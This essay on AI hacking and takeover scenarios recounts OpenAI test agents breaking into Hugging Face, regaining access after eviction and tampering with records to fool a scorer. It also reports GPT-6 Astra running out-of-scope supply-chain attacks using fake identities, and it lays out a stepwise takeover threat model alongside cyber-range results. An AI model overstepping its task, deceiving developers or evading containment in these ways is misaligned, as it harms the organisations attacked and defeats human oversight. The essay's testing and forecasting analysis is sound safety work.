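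The delay makes it easier to believe the part of the Sable story that Kraus thought implausible, in which investigators keep blaming human hackers for an AI's attacks. Hugging Face did better than those investigators, recognising an autonomous AI system within days, but it couldn't tell whose system it was. The company that could have told it didn't yet know that its own agents were involved.

### Why did the first clean-up fail?

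On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI evicted the agents from its package server. It cancelled their credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and started again with an empty server, which erased their message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had found another way to the internet and built a new message board.

These agents were new since the clean-up, but their model still had the behavior it had learned in training, which closing accounts and wiping disks can't remove. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages and getting online through the package server. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that as training went on, agents probed forbidden systems more often and shared data without permission much more often.

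A later incident was an ordinary case of incomplete eviction, in which defenders fail to remove everything an intruder left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left in the package server and used it to make themselves administrators again. They then gained administrator rights over a group of servers in OpenAI's cloud.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gave the leading company's best AI a 1% chance of partially subverting its own data centre in December 2026. The events of 19 July may not count as partial subversion, because OpenAI could still end the test and rebuild the servers. But the agents came closer to it, and earlier, than a reader would expect from a 1% forecast.

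The second clean-up was much more thorough. OpenAI disabled 311 message stores, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected servers. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model that had led the attack. It could do this because it controlled the machines and the model's weights. Nothing that happened in July tested how people would remove an AI that had copied its weights to computers in several countries.

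### How often does this happen?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often agents overstepped their instructions, which the Hugging Face reports couldn't show. In 122 test runs in late July, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, spread over 10 runs (about 8%). An agent also offered malicious code to a software project, but the maintainer rejected it. The 8% figure is not a rate of successful hacking, because an unauthorised action is not necessarily a break-in.

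Even a low rate matters when a company launches many agents. At AISI's rate of 8%, about 800 of 10,000 runs would go out of bounds. OpenAI reports that its models became over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it gave them the software and instructions that its customers' models use. If the same reduction applied to AISI's figure, about eight runs in 10,000 would still go out of bounds. This calculation is only an illustration, because AISI and OpenAI tested different things, and it leaves out cooperation, which made the agents in July far more effective than they would have been alone.

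Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. So unplanned intrusions were not limited to one company or one experimental model. But Anthropic's cases, like OpenAI's, began in tests of hacking ability, where an agent has both the skills and a reason to use them, so they are weak evidence about agents that book travel or write reports.

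Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes two other incidents involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In one, the model came across the answers to a test it was taking, and a tool for reading its internal activity showed it planning to cover its tracks. In the other, it hacked its way onto the internet and then posted details of its exploit on several public websites. The second incident doesn't fit the takeover stories well, because an AI preparing a secret takeover would be unlikely to publicize its success. Neither incident shows what a model would do if it had a long-term plan to protect.

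### Misalignment, bad security, or both?

Alexander thinks the Hugging Face attack is the misalignment that people like him have long predicted. In the best-known illustration, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips, following its instructions in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI's agents were also following instructions, which were to pass a test. Alexander adds that companies train agents by rewarding success, so it's unsurprising that they pursue it by means their makers didn't intend.

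He also lists counterarguments. The agents were taking a hacking test, which could have prompted them to hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and it may have isolated the test badly. Security specialists give the most weight to points like these, and they advise limiting what each account can do and isolating anything that runs untrusted code.

Poor isolation and exposed credentials explain how the agents got in, and misalignment explains why they tried. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar ones as agents become more capable.

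The programmer Simon Willison saw the event as science fiction that had actually happened. He concludes that the best models, without extra safeguards, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". One attack can't establish that, and the claim is hard to disprove, because if a model doesn't find an exploit, anyone can reply that there was none to find. ExploitGym shows how hard it is to check whether one exists. It estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, yet models have produced accepted answers to 78% of all the tasks. Either that estimate is too high or some accepted answers didn't come from the intended flaw.

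Alexander reports that the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a reason to worry less. Alexander compares this to noticing that the first symptom of cancer is only a mild cough. Alexander is right that one mild case doesn't limit how bad a later one could be. The limited damage does count against the prediction that the first large intrusion by AI agents would be a catastrophe, though few of the takeover stories predict that. A fairer reading is that the agents did little damage because their goal didn't require more. They were trying to get information about a test and had no reason to switch off a service they were using.

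### How close was it to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to takeover, and later clarified the remark. In her personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

The attack showed that AIs would break into a real company without instructions, and that hundreds of them would conspire to do it. Doubting either was reasonable a year earlier, but readers of takeover stories no longer have to take these steps on trust. Hacking has three uses in those stories, though, and the agents managed only parts of two. They got out onto the internet, although their model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and they used other people's computers for a few days. They didn't manage the third, which is disabling an opponent.

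A plot can also remain unlikely after half its steps have been completed. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of all five is about 3%. If two of them become certain, it rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%. This fourfold increase is a good reason for alarm, but the takeover still requires the other three steps to succeed.

The policy researcher Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a rogue AI, which has left its makers' servers and is acting to escape human control. By that definition, the July agents misbehaved but were not rogue. Some tampered with records of their own work, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did so to fool an automated scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reasons never included deceiving people. An AI trying to stay free would have had strong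 reason to hide from OpenAI's staff, and might have been harder to find than one that crashed the package server by overusing it.

The incident also set off an argument about the word "magic" between Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon, during a discussion of whether companies could slow AI development. Irving disliked the word and pointed out that people had already drawn up specific plans for a worldwide slowdown. Alexander agreed with him about the word, though he shared Roon's doubt that one company could achieve much by slowing down alone. He recalled critics who used to say that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got in the ordinary way, by raising money.

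Critics of takeover stories make the same charge when they say that an AI hacks whatever the plot requires, though neither man was talking about hacking. People call a step magic when nobody has explained it. An unplanned break-in by a crowd of AI agents would have sounded like magic to many people in 2025, but it turned out to need some leaked credentials, a badly configured account and a few new flaws. Other unexplained steps may turn out to be just as ordinary. But people also use the word for things that never happen, and nothing the agents did at Hugging Face explains how an AI would disable an army's network.

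## Which claims would make a hacking scenario testable?

If a story has an AI disable an army's network, the author can make that step testable by describing the attack more precisely. "The AI hacks the army" is too vague to check, because it could mean reading one clerk's email or silencing every radio. Readers need enough detail to judge from the result of an exercise, or from the news a few years later, whether the author was right.

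A testable claim about hacking has seven parts:

- a class of targets, such as power companies with more than 100,000 customers
- the starting access, which may be an internet connection, a stolen password or an account inside the network
- a time limit
- a success rate
- the defence, including whether anybody is watching for intruders
- a date by which an AI will be able to do it
- a result that would count against the claim

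The scenario should state a spending limit as well as a time limit. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and developers charge by the token, so an attacker with more money can pay for longer attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested.

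Even a claim about cyberwar between states can have most of these parts. In the smaller of the two polls that Dean used, participants imagined that the US and China were sabotaging each other's AI research, and that China's best AI could complete hacking tasks lasting one day. They estimated what length of task the American AI would need to be able to complete for sabotage to add at least a month to America's lead within three months. Their combined answer was about 23 days. If the US ever had that advantage, used it for three months and gained only a week, the answer would look wrong. But the question didn't specify the starting access or the defence, so participants may have pictured quite different attacks.

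### Six claims in place of one phrase

Karnofsky's phrase "thoroughly infiltrating computer systems worldwide" covers at least six tasks. The AIs would have to establish a base on their developer's servers, break into other organisations, find places to run copies, survive attempts to remove them, get into well-guarded systems, and strike many targets at about the same time.

In 2024, METR split a related scenario, called "rogue replication", into steps: AIs escape their developer's control, earn money, obtain computing power for more copies, and evade attempts to shut them down. Not every step requires hacking, because an AI with money can rent servers as other customers do.

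The table turns Karnofsky's phrase into six claims about the best AI available on each date. The numbers are illustrative and are not Karnofsky's.

| Step | Targets and starting access | Defence | Time limit | Success rate | By the end of | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a base | An AI company's servers, from an ordinary agent's account | Automatic monitoring and a security team | 30 days | 50% | 2027 | 5 or fewer successes in 20 |
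| Breaking in | Companies with 500 to 5,000 staff, from the internet | A security team in office hours | 14 days | 30% | 2027 | 2 or fewer in 20 |
| Copying itself | Rented or hijacked servers, from the base | Owners who check customers and look for misuse | Copies still running after 30 days | 50% | 2027 | 5 or fewer in 20 |
| Surviving eviction | Companies that have found the intruder | A professional response team | Access again within 7 days | 20% | 2028 | None in 20 |
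| Reaching guarded systems | Power companies' controls and army command networks, from the internet | A team on duty day and night | 90 days | 10% | 2029 | None in 30 |
| Striking together | 100 guarded networks, from footholds already in place | Defenders who warn one another | 24 hours | 60% | 2030 | Fewer than 60 of the 100 disabled |

The results in the last column depend on how often an AI would do that badly by chance. Suppose an AI really can break into 30% of the companies. The chance that it gets into two or fewer out of 20 is

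0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ ≈ 3.5%,

so a result that poor would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. The same reasoning gives the limits for the other steps, except for the joint strike, which would be a single large exercise.

Detecting rare successes takes more trials. An AI that succeeds against 10% of guarded systems has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, which is why the claim allows for 30 trials. No army would let researchers attack its command network 30 times, so someone would have to build realistic copies.

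CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking how a test result changes a credible path to harm. It describes the path as a ladder where the attacker already has some rungs and AI may add others. An AI that works in its developer's data centre already has an account there, so skill at breaking in from outside adds little to its chance of gaining a base of operations, but matters a great deal when the AI moves on to other companies.

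### Long chains and repeated attempts

A long attack can fail even when every step in it is easy. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the chance of completing it is

0.95³² ≈ 19%.

The chance of completing every step is about 52% at 98% reliability per step and about 72% at 99%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in what a model can do.

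Repeated attempts help the attacker. Three independent attempts with a 30% chance each give

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

But attempts are not independent if the first one alerts the defenders. Suppose that after a failed first attempt, the defenders tighten their network enough to cut each later attempt's chance to 5%. The total is then

0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 37%.

Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. An AI may always succeed against the 30% of companies that use a certain faulty program and never against the others. Its chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company is then 30% no matter how many times it tries, though trying more companies improves its chance of breaking into at least one. A test report should therefore give the number of different networks as well as the number of runs.

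The number of targets the AI must compromise also matters. Suppose it attacks 100 networks, with an independent 60% chance of success against each. It then has about a 97% chance of compromising more than half of them. If the chance against each is 40%, that falls to under 2%. The chance of compromising all 100 is close to zero in both cases. An author who writes that an AI disables its opponents has to decide whether disabling most of them would be enough, since the remaining few might have missiles.

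### AISI's simulated networks

The closest measurements come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to test attackers or defenders. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and involves studying the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving between machines. AISI estimates the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours.

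In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would mean a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 would mean about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the score. Under the same assumption, Mythos would have completed about 18 steps on average in April, but it averaged 22. The failures may have been concentrated at a few hard steps late in the attack, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

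Ten runs are also too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier version of Mythos got stuck in the range's office network, while the newer one finished 3 of 10 runs.

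Both ranges leave out much of what makes real intrusions fail. The model starts with access to the network, so the tests don't show whether it could have broken in. There are no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

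### A better-protected network

AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", and published the first results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate groups of Windows computers for general business, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software on each machine that looks for attacks, and a special workstation for administrators. The model starts with a computer connected to the network but no login, and has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research group.

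The earlier ranges contained a planted route to the goal, but Zero Energy does not. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
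| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about 5% of the time. But they cover only one network, and a mistake in its router helped the models in all of their runs. The models could fake connections that seemed to come from inside, which let them reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

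Zero Energy also had no security team to respond to alarms. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, and the machines lacked the security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, some of which would have given the models more ways in. The results show that an AI can work its way through a fairly well-protected network that nobody is watching. They cover the middle of the attack in the claim about breaking into companies, but not the initial entry or the defenders' response.

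Tests on real software give better evidence of whether an AI can break into a system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, describes tasks on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. A scenario's author should therefore name the kind of system the AI attacks instead of calling it "hard".

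Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven tasks in the highest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results support a story in which an AI breaks into an ordinary phone or database, but not one in which it breaks into the best-protected systems.

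### Copying and acting without permission

An AI that can take over a network may still be unable to set up working copies of itself elsewhere. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests self-replication by splitting it into smaller abilities, such as obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out, and setting up copies. In March 2026, AISI added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of the isolated environment it runs in. RepliBench's first results came from models much weaker than Astra, so they are limited evidence of what the newest models can do.

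OpenAI has found autonomous replication harder to measure than hacking. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists cybersecurity among the risks for which the company has mature tests. It puts autonomous replication in a research category for risks that don't yet meet all of OpenAI's criteria, which include being measurable.

AISI has also tested whether models attack without being asked. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install, as the makers of NotPetya did. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although the target was outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue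 against accurate security reviews.

The 29.2% combines inclination with skill:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Astra may have tried in every run and succeeded in 29% of them, or tried in 30% and almost always succeeded. In takeover stories, the AI has already decided to attack, so an author who wants to use this result needs to know how often Astra succeeds when it tries. Somebody deciding whether to release Astra also needs to know how often it tries.

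When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally. It often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

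OpenAI's own test, described in *Path to Astra* (2026), ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its tasks were modelled on the Hugging Face incident and gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard problem. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may have learned to behave well in that situation without learning a general rule, but this is only a guess because the two tests differ in so many ways. A claim about how often a model attacks without permission has to describe the situation, because a single overall figure would be misleading.

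### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI has a written definition of the level at which hacking ability could open new routes to severe harm, which it calls Critical. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

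On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. In tests by experts, Astra built an attack on a well-protected browser. When someone opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. On 20 recent flaws in a browser component, it wrote exploits much more often than Sol, and it used two new zero-days in the process.

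The definition is more precise than most takeover stories because it specifies the starting instructions and rules out human help. But it has no time limit or success rate, and it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one is. OpenAI's experts and Irregular's may have meant different things by "hardened", which may be why OpenAI could call Astra Critical while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

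An author can cite the designation as evidence that an AI can find new ways into well-protected software, but it doesn't show that the AI could stay in a network after defenders found it, or attack a hundred power companies on the same day.

### TakeOverBench

*Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) announced a website that tries to connect takeover stories directly to tests. PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two organisations concerned with extinction risk from AI, created the site. It starts from nine dangerous capabilities in a 2023 paper, including hacking, deception, long-term planning and self-replication. It presents four takeover scenarios, lists the capabilities each one requires, and shows how models have done on related tests. It lists hacking as a requirement for a scenario in which an AI gains control of weapons of mass destruction.

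The website also shows how many months have passed since anyone updated each test's results, which is useful because a score from a model two generations old can wrongly suggest that current models are far from having a capability.

The tests are still only loosely connected to the stories. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* says that nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would happen, but that stories like its own become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, which cites Karnofsky's essay, makes the same claim. But hacking ability is a matter of degree. An AI may solve 39% of one set of tasks and none of another, and TakeOverBench gives no score at which a scenario becomes possible.

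The makers acknowledge this gap and plan to set such limits for each scenario, then check whether existing tests can measure them. Until they do, no test result could show that one of the four scenarios is still impossible. The table of six claims gives exact limits, but they aren't based on research.

### Steps without a measurement

Two of the six steps have no close measurement among these tests.

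| Step | Nearest measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a base | SandboxEscapeBench, and the incidents at OpenAI in July 2026 | A success rate against a prepared security team |
| Breaking in | Irregular's tests on real software, and Zero Energy | A complete attack from outside, with defenders responding |
| Copying itself | RepliBench | Current models, and owners trying to remove the copies |
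| Surviving eviction | None | Everything |
| Reaching guarded systems | Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 runs | Staff who can operate equipment by hand |
| Striking together | None | Everything |

Researchers could measure survival after eviction fairly easily. After the AI reached its goal in a range such as Zero Energy, a human team would try to remove it with the methods on MITRE's list. A week later, the researchers would check whether it still had access. In the 19 July incident at OpenAI, agents used material that earlier agents had left behind, which shows that the question matters, but researchers can't estimate a success rate from one incident.

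Evidence about detection is limited. AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, with the same alarms as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of their activity. Many companies rely on similar systems, so an intrusion could plausibly go unnoticed at a company that has nothing better. But the agents were looking for configuration mistakes, which may attract less attention than stealing a database.

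A joint strike would be the hardest step to test. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 successful runs would come to only $16,800, but the targets would take a long time to build. AISI spent five months on its one network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Researchers could start with ten smaller networks, each with its own software and defenders, and measure whether an alarm in one protects the rest.

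### How have the predictions done?

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its own range. Engadget quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The network's designers underestimated the models, which counts against the idea that predictions about AI hacking are always exaggerated. The router mistake makes the prediction's failure less clear-cut, because the models faced an easier test than AISI intended.

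Peter Haigh of the NCSC has made another testable prediction. According to Diario TI, he estimates that models anyone can download will reach this level during 2027. In mid-2026, AISI found that two such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps. Running an open model on Zero Energy, with the router repaired, would show whether it had reached this level.

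*AI 2027* is harder to score, even though Dean gave exact figures. The forecast gives the leading company's best AI a hacking horizon of five hours by December 2026, measured against a team of five professionals. AISI estimated that "The Last Ones" would take human experts 20 hours, and Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 runs in May. If five people could divide that work perfectly, they would finish in four hours. On that assumption, Mythos was close to Dean's December figure seven months early.

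But Dean divides results from hacking competitions by five, and the same correction may apply to "The Last Ones", which was designed to have a solution. Dividing four hours by five gives 48 minutes, almost exactly what Dean forecast for December 2025, which would make Mythos five months late. The same test result can support either verdict because Dean didn't specify in advance how to convert a score on a range into a horizon. Timing human experts on Zero Energy would help, because it has no planted route and wouldn't need the correction.

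In 2025, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. His reasons were that AIs were improving especially quickly at programming, hacking doesn't require laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He also expected intense pressure on governments to step in once AI had mastered cyberwarfare.

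He was right if "scare" means alarm about things that AIs have actually done, because the first such events to worry governments in 2026 were intrusions. In September, for example, Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister had confirmed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics website. But he was wrong if "scare" means that companies took precautions, since OpenAI first treated a model as High risk in biology in July 2025 and did so for cybersecurity only in February 2026.

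He could have avoided the ambiguity by predicting, for example, that the first emergency order by a G7 government in response to an AI-enabled attack would concern hacking. But that would still be a claim about what alarms people, and AI hacking could frighten every government in the world even if it were useless for taking one over.

### Do tests of present models apply to stronger ones?

Defenders of takeover stories can object that the AI in the story is far more capable than any model AISI has tested, so a present model's failure means very little. Zero Energy supports this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved every run it completed. Treating Sol's score as a limit on what AI could do would have been a mistake within two months.

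Trends in hacking ability help only a little. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than both trends predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because the two models almost never fail even its longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. Extending these trends to an AI that can defeat an army goes far beyond the data.

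A stronger model might also hide its abilities. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance among the risks it is still learning to measure. If an AI wanted to look harmless, it could fail on purpose, so researchers couldn't treat its failures as proof that it lacked an ability. Its successes would still be evidence of ability, since it can't solve a cyber range twelve times by accident.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing the defence without the AI. They can assume that the intruder has already succeeded at the part of the attack that depends on skill, and give human testers full administrator's rights over a power company's office network. If the testers can't reach the substations because no connection exists, a cleverer intruder couldn't reach them by that route either. If staff can restore power by hand within six hours, as they did in Ukraine, they can probably do it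 whoever caused the blackout. Such a test doesn't cover routes that nobody thought to include, but its result still holds when a company releases a better model.

### Could the decisive test come too late?

The other objection is that only an actual takeover could conclusively test a takeover story. A critic who demands proof of the last step is therefore asking people to wait until the joint strike has worked, when they can no longer update their forecasts or respond.

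This is a good reason to test the earlier steps first and to decide beforehand how to respond to the results. If the best models regularly failed to survive eviction, any plot that depended on surviving it would be much less plausible, even if nobody had tested a joint strike. Success at the early steps wouldn't prove that the later ones would work, but it could still justify precautions. OpenAI's framework likewise requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development too for one at the Critical level.

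The limits also have to leave room for progress between tests. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, then a model tested once a year could be followed by one that handles tasks

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

times as long before the next test. With a test every three months, the factor is about 1.6. A company that tests once a year should therefore act when its models can do about a sixth of what would be dangerous, while one that tests every three months can wait until they can do nearly two thirds.

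Testing has its own dangers. The attack on Hugging Face and the unauthorised actions that AISI recorded both began in tests of hacking ability. The more closely a range resembles a real network, the more harm an agent could do by escaping from it, so the most realistic tests need the strongest isolation. Exercises without an AI don't carry this risk. A power company can check this year whether its staff could run the substations with every office computer switched off.
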